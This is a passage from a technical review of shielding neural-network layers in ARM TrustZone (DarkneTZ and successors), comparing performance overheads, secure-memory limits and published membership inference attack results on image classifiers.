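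Start-up is probably only part of the explanation. Shielding just the softmax and cost function also requires a trusted application, but added only about 3%, and the application reserved the same amount of memory in every configuration. The sharp increases came when convolutional layers were moved into the secure world. Mo and colleagues suggest that layers with weights need extra operations there, such as allocating memory. Decrypting more weights and computing the convolutions may also contribute. A preloaded application would still have to compute the convolutions for every prediction.

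Yang and colleagues measured the slowdown from shielding the last three layers of several networks on a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a cheap single-board computer. CPU time per image rose from 4.65 to 13.06 seconds for AlexNet and from 4.19 to 5.30 seconds for ResNet-20, whose last layers are much lighter. These figures don't directly measure DarkneTZ, because Yang and colleagues fed large layers through the secure world in pieces, each requiring another transfer. They do show that the slowdown depends heavily on which layers a designer shields, even when the number of layers is the same.

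Shielding the fully connected layer as well as the softmax probably added little overhead on the small networks, because Mo and colleagues report no sharp increase at that point. Their earlier experiments with VGG-7 on a Raspberry Pi 3 support this, since moving the fully connected layer into TrustZone did not lengthen fine-tuning, whereas moving convolutional layers did.

Layers without weights can add a surprising amount of overhead when they are shielded during training. Two examples are max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch, and dropout, which switches off random activations. In Darknet, both operate directly on the preceding layer's data, so to hide either one, DarkneTZ has to copy the preceding layer into the secure world too. Mo and colleagues recommend shielding both layers together, since the device has to move both anyway.

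These percentages also depend on how fast the rest of the network runs. Mo and colleagues found that shielding on the Raspberry Pi added only 1.94% to fine-tuning time on MNIST and 1.62% on CIFAR-10. They attribute the lower overhead to the Pi's slower processor, on which ordinary computation takes longer and the extra work for TrustZone is therefore a smaller share of the total.

For the same reason, the 3% overhead may be higher on a modern phone. Mo and colleagues ran everything on the main processor and suggest moving the exposed layers to a graphics processor (GPU) or a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip designed for this kind of arithmetic. Suppose a prediction takes 100 milliseconds and shielding adds 3. If an NPU cuts the 100 milliseconds to 10, the same 3 milliseconds become an overhead of 30%, though the user might never notice the delay.

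At the minimal setting, which shields only the softmax and cost function, power consumption during inference rose by about 3% and memory use in the normal world did not increase. Neither CPU time nor power measures how long the user waits. The CPU measurements exclude input and output, such as reading the weights from storage, so the first prediction could take longer than the measured CPU time.

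### Why the end of the network fits

The main limit on the number of shielded layers is secure memory. A fully connected layer with $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs has $mn$ weights, and each takes 4 bytes at the usual 32-bit precision. An output layer that turns 1,000 features into scores for 1,000 classes therefore needs

$$1{,}000 \times 1{,}000 \times 4 \text{ bytes} = 4{,}000{,}000 \text{ bytes} \approx 3.8 \text{ MiB}$$

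The 1,000 biases add only 4,000 bytes. The total agrees with a test by Mo and colleagues on a smaller board with 5 MiB of secure memory, where an output layer for 1,000 classes took 4 MiB and left almost no room.

The same calculation gives quite different results for other layers. The AlexNet rows in this table use the layer sizes that Mo and colleagues list, and the last two rows use the standard versions of two ImageNet classifiers.

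| Layer | Number of weights | Memory at 32 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer, 256 features to 100 classes | 25,600 | 0.1 MiB |
| AlexNet, fifth convolutional layer | 589,824 | 2.3 MiB |
| AlexNet, fourth convolutional layer | 884,736 | 3.4 MiB |
| Output layer, 1,000 features to 1,000 classes | 1,000,000 | 3.8 MiB |
| ResNet-50, output layer (2,048 features) | 2,048,000 | 7.8 MiB |
| VGG-16, output layer (4,096 features) | 4,096,000 | 15.6 MiB |

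Mo and colleagues conclude that 16 MiB is enough for at least the last layer of practical networks. By this calculation, the output layer of ResNet-50 would fit in the 14 MiB available to the trusted application, but that of VGG-16 would not. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32 would reduce the VGG-16 layer to 3.9 MiB, and they recommend this kind of compression for small TEEs.

Besides weights, the trusted application has to hold its own code, the activations it is working on and, during training, a gradient for each weight. On the HiKey board it reserved 11,408 KiB (about 11.1 MiB) however many layers it contained. This left less than 3 MiB of the 14 MiB for any other trusted application running at the same time. Because shielding only the softmax reserved as much memory as shielding several layers, a provider has little reason to leave part of the reservation unused.

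Activations are the reason why the first layers, which have very few weights, are still awkward to shield. The first convolutional layer of VGG-16 has only 1,728 weights, which take less than 7 KiB. But for a standard photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it produces 64 values at every position:

$$224 \times 224 \times 64 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 12.3 \text{ MiB}$$

These outputs alone would nearly fill the secure memory, and they would then have to pass through a 2 MiB shared buffer to reach the exposed layers. At the end of the network, 1,000 penultimate activations take only about 4 KiB, and the final output can be a single class label. Convolutions also often need large temporary buffers. Yang and colleagues note that one layer's peak memory can reach several hundred megabytes.

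The output layer also needs little computation. With 1,000 features and 1,000 classes, it takes about a million multiplications, whereas Mo and colleagues give 810 million operations for the whole of Darknet Reference, one of the smaller ImageNet networks they tested. Shielding the final layers requires only one transfer into the secure world and one out, while shielding a block in the middle would send activations back to the normal world for the remaining layers.

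A designer unaware of membership inference might therefore choose the same layers. This doesn't weaken the privacy argument, but it makes the popularity of shielding the last layers poor evidence that they are the best ones to hide. In the 2019 measurements on VGG-7, the last convolutional layer had the highest privacy risk. The secure world can also hold such a layer if the network is as small as AlexNet or VGG-7. Yang and colleagues say that DarkneTZ can run only the last layer of VGG-7 in a TEE, but Mo and colleagues report timings with convolutional layers of both networks shielded. On larger networks, the output layer may leave too little secure memory for any convolutional layer.

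### TrustZone on devices of 2025 and 2026

Phones now have far more memory than the HiKey board, but their secure memory has not grown in proportion. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that manufacturers still set aside a limited amount of secure memory when the phone starts, but doesn't give a size for phones on sale. For OP-TEE, Yang and colleagues put the maximum at 16 MB for an application's main working memory and 2 MB for its stack, close to what DarkneTZ had in 2020.

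Manufacturers could reserve more memory for the secure world, since it can be part of a device's ordinary DRAM, but the normal world then loses that memory permanently. *Tessera* (2026) gives the example of a phone with 8 GB that reserves 2 GB and has 6 GB left for everything else, even though most of the reserved memory is unused at any moment during a prediction.

Reserving memory only when a model needs it is difficult because of how TrustZone marks memory as secure. The hardware protects just eight regions, and each must be one unbroken stretch of physical memory (Wang, Shi and colleagues, *TZ-LLM*, 2025). After a phone has been running for a while, its free memory is scattered in small pieces, so the operating system has to move other data to clear a large enough stretch. Wu and colleagues measured the delay on a development board with 16 GB of memory, half of it in use. Obtaining 8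 GB in one stretch took 6.44 seconds, while an ordinary allocation took 0.56 seconds. An image classifier's last layers need only about a thousandth of that memory, so a small fixed reservation is still workable for them.

Lack of access to fast processors is a bigger obstacle to shielding more layers. Manufacturers assign the NPU to the normal world because apps there use it for jobs such as recognising text in photographs. Switching it between the two worlds is hard because its driver keeps track of the chip's state and is too large to copy safely into the secure world. A trusted application therefore has to use the main processor and, in traditional TEEs, only one thread, as Wang and colleagues note. Wu and colleagues timed the computation before the first word of an answer from a language model with 8 billion parameters. It took 30.06 seconds on the main processor in the secure world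 and 1.94 seconds on the NPU in the normal world. The delay would be much less noticeable for a small output layer, but it grows with every layer moved into the secure world.

Wang and colleagues built a prototype that gets around both restrictions. It enlarges the secure memory as the model loads and lends the NPU to the secure world for individual jobs. Only a small part of the NPU's driver, about 1,000 lines of code, runs in the secure world. The prototype runs on a development board with a Rockchip processor and requires changes to both operating systems, so an app developer can't simply add it to phones people already own.

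Microcontrollers with the smaller variant of TrustZone have much less secure memory, tens of kilobytes according to Kiri and colleagues. Even an output layer with 256 features and 100 classes, which takes up 100 KiB, would generally be too large without compression.

More powerful edge computers can hold a whole compressed network in the secure world. In *TEE-X*, Wilson, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) used OP-TEE on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots and similar machines. They compressed DeiT-Small, an image classifier of about 83 MB, to between 1.75 and 3.48 MB and ran it entirely in the secure world. Peak memory use was between 10.1 and 21.9 MB, so the limit that Yang and colleagues give for OP-TEE does not apply to every device. The HiKey board would have had room for only the smallest version.

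Wilson and colleagues also sped up the computation with instructions that let the main processor handle four numbers at once. They avoided the GPU because using it could have revealed the weights. For the uncompressed model, the instructions cut the time for one image from 4.43 to 1.80 seconds without changing its accuracy. Compression cut the time further, to 1.08 seconds, but reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 97.3% to 96.5%. On the harder ImageNet task, a compressed version of 4.63 MB reached 76.4% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for the original.

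## Does hiding the last layers stop membership inference?

Mo and colleagues report that shielding only the last layer reduced a strong membership inference attack to random guessing. If this holds in general, a provider can protect its training data with about 3% more CPU time and leave nearly the whole network in the normal world. But earlier work using the same attack found plenty of membership information in layers this design leaves exposed, and two later groups inferred membership better than chance without access to the last layer.

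### The DarkneTZ experiment

Mo and colleagues attacked three image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG-7 and ResNet-110, on two image collections, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet Tiny. They used published models for CIFAR-100 and trained their own for ImageNet Tiny. They used the white-box attack of Nasr and colleagues, which learns from examples whose membership the attacker already knows. On CIFAR-100, they trained the attack on 25,000 members and 5,000 non-members and tested it on 5,000 other images of each kind.

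The experiments shielded layers in two orders. The first order started from the front, hiding the first layer, then the first two, and so on until the whole network was in the secure world. The attacker could still see the output, the loss and the gradients of the later layers. The second order started from the back, hiding the last layer, then the last two, and so on. This also hid the output and the loss, so the attacker had only the activations of the exposed layers, plus their gradients if the device fine-tuned the model as well as making predictions.

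Hiding the first layers made little difference to the attack's precision. Hiding only the last layer reduced it to about 50%, the precision of random guessing on a balanced test.

| Data | Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack precision, nothing shielded | Attack precision with DarkneTZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | AlexNet | 97.0% | 43.9% | 84.7% | 51.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-7 | 83.8% | 62.7% | 71.5% | 50.5% |
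| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 99.6% | 72.4% | 88.3% | 50.6% |
| ImageNet Tiny | AlexNet | 40.3% | 31.5% | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| ImageNet Tiny | VGG-7 | 57.1% | 48.6% | 54.2% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet Tiny | ResNet-110 | 62.1% | 54.2% | 54.6% | 50.2% |

Only the CIFAR-100 results are much of a test of the defence. The ImageNet Tiny networks had hardly overfitted, with gaps of 8 or 9 percentage points between training and test accuracy, so the attack did little better than chance even without shielding. This was due more to how Mo and colleagues trained the networks than to the images. When Yang and colleagues trained an AlexNet on the same collection, their attack on the unprotected network reached 94.1% accuracy.

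The runs that shield layers from front to back show that an attacker who can see the last layers doesn't need the first ones, which agrees with what Nasr and colleagues found. The back-to-front runs seem to show that once the last layers are hidden, an attacker learns nothing from the rest. DarkneTZ depends on this second claim, which conflicts with the earlier work.

### The conflict over AlexNet

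Nasr and colleagues distinguished members from non-members with 74.1% accuracy using only the output of AlexNet's second-to-last layer. Shielding the last layer leaves that output readable, so an attacker who has it and the activations of every earlier layer should do about as well. However, Mo and colleagues measured an attack precision of 51.1% with the last layer shielded.

The two figures use different measures, but that can't account for the gap. On a balanced test, an attack with precision $q$ and recall $r$ has a false-positive rate of $r(1-q)/q$, so its accuracy is

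$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{r\,(2q-1)}{2q}$$

With a precision $q$ of 0.511, even an attack that flags every member is only 52.2% accurate. An attack that is 74.1% accurate would need much higher precision.

The targets were also similar. Both groups attacked an AlexNet that correctly classified nearly all of its training images but only about 44% of new CIFAR-100 images. Both also trained the attack on five members for every non-member. That imbalance can hide a weak signal, because the attack learns to classify doubtful records as members. It then labels almost every record a member, and its precision drifts towards 50%. But Nasr and colleagues still reached 74.1% with the same mix, so the imbalance would explain the conflict only if the two groups handled it differently.

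The attacker's inputs are more promising to examine. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attack the record's correct label, whereas Mo and colleagues don't mention the label among their attack's inputs. Without the label, an attacker can tell that the activations point strongly to some class, but not whether that class is correct. If Mo and colleagues left it out, they unfairly weakened the attack, since someone who holds a record will usually know its label.

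A missing label can't explain the fine-tuning results, though, because the attacker there also had the gradients of the loss for the exposed layers, and these depend on the correct label. Nasr and colleagues got 74.6% from the gradient of AlexNet's second-to-last layer. Mo and colleagues say that leakage during fine-tuning was very similar to leakage during inference, which means close to none.

The most likely remaining explanation is that the attack network failed to learn, but this is a guess, since neither paper tests it. An attack network that fails to learn scores the same 50% as one attacking a network that reveals nothing. Mo and colleagues gave theirs every exposed layer at once, including early layers with many activations and little membership information, and it may have failed to pick out the useful layers. They argue that their attacker could hardly have done better because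 it had half the dataset to learn from, but this only rules out a shortage of examples.

Another experiment by Mo and colleagues gives more reason to doubt the attack. They exposed every layer that has weights and protected only the output. The device returned confidence scores for the top class, the top five classes, or all the classes. In each case, the attack's precision fell to around 50% on the CIFAR-100 networks.

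The last of these is very hard to believe, because Nasr and colleagues reached 74.2% on AlexNet from the confidence vector alone. The DarkneTZ paper's discussion instead describes the outputs as ranks for the top five and for all classes, which would reveal less than scores. Even ranks wouldn't protect the model in this setup, because the softmax contains no secret weights. An attacker who can read the class scores leaving the last fully connected layer can easily compute the confidence vector. The attack apparently failed because the experiment withheld the confidence vector, which a real attacker could have reconstructed.

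The meaning of "output layer" also affects the headline claim of 3% overhead, which is for shielding only the softmax and the cost function. If the "output layer" in the privacy experiment means only those two, the protection is illusory. If it includes the fully connected layer, the shielding does hide information from the attacker, and the extra overhead on small networks is probably minor.

### What happened when others tried

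Yang and colleagues retested DarkneTZ with a gradient-based attack. They trained the target on one half of each dataset and a shadow model on the other, then trained a classifier to recognise members from the shadow model's gradients. Their attacker therefore knew none of the target's training records, while the attacker in the original experiment knew 25,000.

| Data | Network | Nothing shielded | DarkneTZ | Last three layers shielded, weights compressed |
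|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | AlexNet | 88.0% | 65.1% | 59.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 77.9% | 72.4% | 66.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-20 | 85.0% | 60.6% | 49.7% |
| ImageNet Tiny | AlexNet | 94.1% | 70.7% | 59.1% |
| ImageNet Tiny | VGG-16 | 75.5% | 62.4% | 60.0% |
| ImageNet Tiny | ResNet-20 | 65.1% | 61.0% | 57.0% |

DarkneTZ weakened the attack in all six cases but never brought it down to chance (50%). The design that Yang and colleagues propose, shown in the final column, did better, but it brought the attack down to chance on only one network. They saw no further benefit from shielding more than three layers.

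They generously assume that the attacker can take the gradients of the exposed layers from the device's memory. A device that only makes predictions never computes gradients, and the attacker can't compute them exactly without the shielded weights. The test is therefore closest to the fine-tuning case. Mo and colleagues reported leakage near chance in that case too, so the two results do disagree. The test also comes from a group promoting a competing design, and they don't say how many members and non-members it included, so 50% would be the wrong benchmark if non-members were scarce.

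*SelTZ* (2024), a later TrustZone design that takes DarkneTZ as its main point of comparison, claims to cut the success of membership attacks from over 90% to near 50%. It keeps the activation outputs of all layers, as well as the final output, in the secure world. An attacker therefore doesn't get the penultimate activations, which are the values at issue in the conflict over AlexNet, so the result is not evidence that hiding the last layer alone would be enough.

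### Rebuilding the missing layer

All these attacks use the exposed layers as they are, but an attacker could also try to replace the shielded part. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) did this systematically in *No Privacy Left Outside*, against DarkneTZ and four other kinds of partial shielding. They assume the device returns only a label, which is stricter than DarkneTZ requires. To check that this is realistic, they examined 24 popular Android apps that run models on the device, and all of them returned labels without confidence scores.

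Their attacker works in three stages:

1. Find a public model with the same architecture as the target, or an equivalent one, and overwrite its layers with the exposed layers copied from the device. If only the last layer is shielded, everything except that layer now comes from the target.
2. Send some records to the device and train the combined model on the labels that come back. The attacker may send fewer records than 1% of the size of the training set, so fewer than 500 for a training set of 50,000. The result is the surrogate model.
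3. Run an ordinary membership attack on the surrogate. The attacker owns this model and can read its whole confidence vector, even though the device never released one.

For the last stage, the attacker needs separate records of the same kind to train a classifier that distinguishes members from non-members by their confidence vectors. The method relies on membership information passing from the target to the surrogate. For example, an exposed layer may have learned to respond to the background of one training photograph. It responds the same way in the surrogate, so a rebuilt last layer that connects this response to roughly the right class will be unusually confident about that photograph.

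This also explains why the attack can beat the one in the DarkneTZ paper. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations used naive attackers who didn't build a surrogate from public models or data. The explanation doesn't resolve the conflict over AlexNet, because Nasr and colleagues got their 74.1% without a surrogate.

The main results cover three networks, each trained on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL10 (photographs in ten classes) and UTKFace (photographs of faces, which the networks sort by race). The table averages the attack's accuracy over the four datasets. When the whole model was shielded, the accuracy was 50% in every case.

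| Network | Nothing shielded | Last layer shielded | Share of the margin over 50% that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 68.4% | 58.8% | 48% |
| ResNet18 | 73.0% | 67.1% | 74% |
| VGG16 | 67.3% | 65.9% | 92% |
| All twelve cases | 69.6% | 63.9% | 71% |

Hiding the last layer removed about half of the attacker's advantage on AlexNet and almost none on VGG16. The defense did worst on ResNet18 with CIFAR-100, where attack accuracy fell from 82.75% to 81.10%, and best on VGG16 with UTKFace, where it fell from 58.73% to 52.79%. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why the networks differ. In their model-stealing tests, the surrogate models copied the two deeper networks more faithfully than AlexNet, so perhaps the attacker rebuilt a better last layer for those two.

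Another attack used the surrogates' gradients. Averaged over the same twelve cases, its success rate was 71.1% with nothing shielded and 62.1% with the last layer shielded, so the overall result doesn't depend on reading confidence vectors. The two attacks could still differ a lot in individual cases. On ResNet18 with CIFAR-100, shielding the last layer lowered the gradient attack's success rate from 89.1% to 72.8%, a far bigger drop than for the confidence attack.

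AlexNet on CIFAR-100 is the one case that all four groups studied, though each had its own attack and the networks were not identical.

| Attack | Measure | Nothing shielded | Without the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mo and colleagues, exposed layers | Precision | 84.7% | 51.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues, gradients of a surrogate | Accuracy | 62.5% | 53.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues, confidence of a surrogate | Accuracy | 78.3% | 63.3% |
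| Yang and colleagues, gradients | Accuracy | 88.0% | 65.1% |
| Nasr and colleagues, second-to-last layer's output | Accuracy | 74.6% | 74.1% |

In the bottom row, the figure with nothing shielded is for the last layer's output. The figures range from 51% to 74%. The high ones matter more to a provider choosing a defence, because they show that the information is there for an attacker to find, while a low one shows only that one attack failed.

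### How many layers would be enough?

Zhang and colleagues next moved more layers into the TEE, working back from the output, until the confidence attack did about as badly as against whole-model shielding. They measured the overhead as the share of the network's additions and multiplications done inside the TEE.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL10 | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 15.78% | 15.78% | 15.78% | 15.78% |
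| ResNet18 | 23.97% | 23.97% | 23.97% | 23.97% |
| VGG16 | 9.03% | 21.07% | 6.02% | 3.01% |

The average is 16.51%. For the gradient attack it is 15.0%, and in one of the twelve cases the last layer alone was enough. Two larger networks, ResNet34 and VGG19, needed more against the confidence attack, between 7% and 55%.

These figures support part of the reasoning behind DarkneTZ. When Zhang and colleagues instead shielded layers forward from the input, they had to put 68.46% of the computation in the TEE to get the same protection. Choosing layers at random from the middle took 42.28%, and choosing the largest weights throughout the network took 56.05%. The end of the network is therefore the right place to start when defending against membership inference, but DarkneTZ stops too early when it hides only one layer.

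The next step is small for AlexNet. Its share of 15.78% matches the arithmetic in the fifth convolutional layer, the last before the fully connected layer. DarkneTZ could hold that layer in TrustZone on the HiKey board, but one-off predictions would be much slower.

ResNet18 is harder to fit in the trusted application's memory. Going by the standard layer sizes, 23.97% of its computation corresponds to its whole final group of convolutional layers, which contains about 8.4 million weights. At 32 bits each, these weights take up 32 MiB, more than twice the 14 MiB that the trusted application had on the HiKey board. Compressed to 8 bits each, they would take up 8 MiB and might fit.

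The slowdown would also be considerable on a device that normally runs its models on a GPU. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a TEE computed about 30 times more slowly than a GPU. At that ratio, moving 16.51% of the computation into the TEE would make a prediction take nearly six times as long, not counting transfers between the TEE and the GPU. The ratio comes from work on cloud-style TEEs, so it could be higher or lower on a phone with TrustZone.

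Zhang and colleagues also object that the provider can't know in advance where to cut the network. VGG16 needed seven times as much shielded computation on CIFAR-100 as on UTKFace. For AlexNet and ResNet18, however, the same cut worked on all four datasets. A provider could instead shield as much as fits, as DarkneTZ allows, but would still have to test the shielded model with an attack to find out whether that was enough.

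### Is 50% the right yardstick?

The reviewers who accepted the paper for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy called its assessment comprehensive and rigorous. Their published concerns were about the encryption in a replacement design the paper also proposes. But the evaluation has weaknesses too, most importantly its baseline.

When the whole model is shielded, the attacker starts from a public model that has never seen the private data, trains it on a few labels from the device, and then searches it for signs of membership. That model contains almost no trace of the private data, so all twelve scores are exactly 50%, which Zhang and colleagues call comparable to a random guess. This shows that this particular attack fails without exposed layers, but not that a device returning only labels keeps its training set private.

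Leino and Fredrikson's naive attack, which flags every correctly classified record, makes the difference plain, because it needs only one query and one label. On a balanced test, its accuracy follows directly from how far the model has overfitted:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{training accuracy} - \text{test accuracy}}{2}$$

The AlexNet that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 classified 99.99% of its training images correctly and 47.91% of new ones. The naive attack would therefore be right 76.0% of the time, even with every layer in the TEE. Their surrogate attack was right 63.3% of the time with all but the last layer exposed. Averaged over the twelve cases, the naive attack would be right 61.0% of the time, close to the surrogate attack's 63.9%.

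So most of the leakage in those averages may have nothing to do with the exposed layers. For AlexNet, the naive attack beat the surrogate attack on all four datasets, so the benchmark gives no evidence that exposing the earlier layers helped the attacker learn more than labels alone would reveal. For ResNet18 and VGG16, however, the surrogate attack beat the naive one by between 5 and 14 points on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL10 (81.1% against 69.2% for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100). In those cases the exposed layers did leak extra information, and shielding only the last layer protected less than shielding the whole model would, at least against these two attacks.

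Finding a public model that closely matches the target matters less to the attacker when only the last layer is shielded, because the layers copied from the target replace nearly all of the public model. DarkneTZ also leaves a description of the architecture in the normal world. Zhang and colleagues started their target networks from public models, so the attacker could always find a good match. This would be harder if the provider had trained an unusual network from scratch. The public model should matter more when a larger part of the network is hidden.

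Small differences between the scores also mean little. On VGG16, the attack scored higher with the last layer shielded than with nothing shielded on two of the datasets, by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on STL10. Hiding a layer can't give an attacker more information, so either the scores vary by a couple of points from run to run, or the attack on the unprotected network didn't use all the information available.

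All of the target networks in the main results had also memorised their training sets almost perfectly, with training accuracies of at least 99.9%. This makes them useful for measuring how much of a large leak a defence fails to stop. A network whose training stopped earlier would leak less even without a defence, as the ImageNet Tiny networks of Mo and colleagues show.

Finally, every figure here is either an average over members and non-members, in a test where chance is 50%, or a precision at a single threshold. For a typical person, such averages exaggerate the danger. Suppose an attack is right 81.1% of the time about members and non-members alike, as in the worst case for ResNet18. If 10% of the people it examines are members, only 32% of those it flags will have been in the training set. At 63.9% accuracy, the share is 16%. Jebreel and colleagues would require 95% for a serious threat.

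The risk to a few people could be much higher than the average. None of the experiments on shielded networks described here reports how many members an attack finds at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the measure that Carlini and colleagues recommend. Even the configurations that reduced the surrogate attack to chance may therefore leave some training records easy to identify.

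## What can still be learned from the answers the device returns?

Even a network that runs entirely in the secure world has to return answers to the app, and an attacker who controls the normal world can read those answers and request more. How much they reveal depends on whether the device returns the full confidence vector, scores for the top few classes, or just the predicted label.

### What each kind of answer reveals

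An attacker who knows a record's correct label needs only the probability that the network gives to that label to compute the loss.

| The device returns | What the attacker learns about the loss |
|---|---|
| Full confidence vector | The exact loss on every record |
| Top five classes with scores | The exact loss if the correct class is among the five, otherwise a minimum |
| Top class with its score | The exact loss if the prediction is correct, otherwise a minimum |
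| Label only | Whether the prediction is correct |

Suppose the device returns only the top class, with a score of 0.70, and the prediction is wrong. The correct class can then have a probability of at most 0.30, so the loss is at least 1.20. The attacker has little need for the exact loss, because one this high already suggests that the record was not in the training set. An overfitted network classifies nearly all its training records correctly, and for those the returned score gives the attacker the exact loss. Returning fewer scores therefore mostly hides details about non-members.

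This makes DarkneTZ's output experiment harder to accept. Mo and colleagues reported an attack precision of around 50% for every output they tested, from the top class with its score to all the classes. They did not test a device that returns only a label, but a label should have been enough to beat 50%. Their AlexNet had a training accuracy of 97.0% and a test accuracy of 43.9%, so on a balanced test the naive attack of Leino and Fredrikson, which flags every correctly classified record, would have a precision of

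$$\frac{97.0}{97.0 + 43.9} \approx 68.8\%$$

The same calculation gives 57.2% for VGG-7 and 57.9% for ResNet-110. Every output that Mo and colleagues tested includes the top class, with either scores or ranks, so each contains at least this much information about membership.

The result is better explained by a weak attack than by a safe output. The outputs would be uninformative only if the scores looked alike for members and non-members and the attacker ignored the correct label. Heavily altering the scores inside the secure world could make them look alike, and Mo and colleagues mention normalizing the output to control leakage, but a real attacker has no reason to ignore the label.

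### The likelihood-ratio attack

An ordinary black-box attack needs only the confidence vector, but a fixed loss threshold works poorly because some records are easy to classify. Any reasonably accurate network will assign high confidence to a typical photograph of a horse, whether or not it trained on that photograph.

LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues, corrects for this by estimating how confident a network should be about each record:

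1. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the record in the training set and half without it.
2. For each shadow model, the attacker takes the probability $p$ of the correct class and converts it to a logit, $\phi = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Logits roughly follow a bell curve, so a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ are enough to describe each half.
3. The attacker queries the target model and compares how well its logit fits the two curves:

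$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

A ratio $\Lambda$ well above 1 indicates a member. The table applies the formula to two invented photographs, with a standard deviation of 1 for every curve.

| | Ordinary photograph | Unusual photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Target's probability for the correct class | 98% | 98% |
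| Loss | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Target's logit | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Average logit of models trained without it | 4.0 | 0 |
| Average logit of models trained with it | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.84 | About 1,900 |

A loss threshold can't distinguish these photographs. LiRA gives slight evidence that the ordinary one is not a member and strong evidence that the unusual one is. Even if only one photograph in a hundred were a member, a likelihood ratio of 1,900 would mean the unusual one had about a 95% probability of being a member.

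Most of this improvement does not show up in average accuracy. On CIFAR-10, LiRA's balanced accuracy was 63.8%, only slightly above the loss threshold's 59.4%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, however, LiRA found 8.4% of members there, while the loss threshold found none. LiRA found 27.6% on CIFAR-100 at the same rate. An older attack that concentrates on unusual records was only 53.5% accurate on CIFAR-10, yet it found 2.2% of members at that false-positive rate.

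Carlini and colleagues also tried adding information from gradients, which requires access to the weights. This raised the AUC but found no more members at low false-positive rates, which matter most for identifying individuals. In that test, a device that returned its full confidence vector would therefore have exposed at least as many members at those rates as one that also revealed its gradients.

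LiRA's main drawback is that it needs many shadow models. Jebreel and colleagues consider training the required 32 to 256 impractical in most realistic scenarios, but this seems to overstate the difficulty for the small image classifiers considered here. Carlini and colleagues needed about six minutes to train a CIFAR model, so training 256 one after another would take about 26 hours. Suitable data may be harder to get than computing time. The attack worked equally well when the shadow models' training data did not overlap with the target's, but found fewer members when the attacker's images came from a different source.

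### How well it works against carefully trained models

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) tested LiRA on networks trained with standard methods to avoid overfitting, such as showing the network altered copies of each image and switching off random activations. In some experiments they also used transfer learning, starting from a network already trained on public images. The attacker had 256 shadow models.

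| Data | Training | Test accuracy | Test loss ÷ training loss | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Baseline | 93.6% | 71.0 | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Less overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Less overfitting, transfer learning | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Baseline | 69.3% | 10.2 | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Less overfitting | 68.2% | 1.5 | 3.1% |
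| CIFAR-100 | Less overfitting, transfer learning | 83.6% | 1.8 | 2.4% |

Better training greatly weakened the attack and lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point. Transfer learning made the networks both more accurate and harder to attack. The gap in accuracy between training images and new ones can be a misleading measure of overfitting. In the CIFAR-10 baseline it was only 6 points, but the loss was 71 times as high on new images as on training images. If the device had returned only labels, an attacker with a single query per record would have missed most of that difference.

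The remaining leakage is enough to identify some records. Each CIFAR-10 network had about 30,000 training images, so 2.7% is roughly 800 of them. The attack would also wrongly flag about 30 of an equal number of non-members.

These figures assume the attacker can set the threshold using the target's own training data. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues also tested an attacker who set it using the shadow models, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.001%. When 10% of records were members, average precision on CIFAR-10 was 91% with the standard methods alone and 71% when transfer learning was added. When only 1% were members, average precision with the standard methods alone fell to 67%. Precision varied widely between target models, so the attacker couldn't know how far to trust any one result.

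However, setting the threshold this way did little harm to precision against the overfitted baselines. Those baselines are the better comparison for the DarkneTZ experiments' CIFAR-100 networks, which had also overfitted. CIFAR-100 is generally a demanding test for a defence. In *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026), 13 of 14 black-box attacks scored higher on it than on CIFAR-10.

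### When the device returns only a label

A single correct label is weak evidence that a person's record was in the training data. The CIFAR-10 models that Carlini and colleagues attacked correctly classified all their training images and 90% of new ones. Flagging every correctly classified record as a member would catch every member, but also 90% of non-members. If 10% of the records were members, only 11% of the flagged records would be members.

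An attacker can learn more by altering the record and querying the device again. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) and *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (Li and Zhang, 2020) present attacks that measure how much a record must change before its predicted label does. Training tends to move the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, away from the training records, so members usually withstand larger changes. The attacker can add random noise, shift or rotate an image, or search for the smallest change that flips the label.

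A classifier with two classes and a single layer shows why this works. Its logit is $w \cdot x + b$, and the distance $d$ from a record $x$ to the boundary is $|w \cdot x + b| / \lVert w \rVert$. For the predicted class, this gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \lVert w \rVert \, d$$

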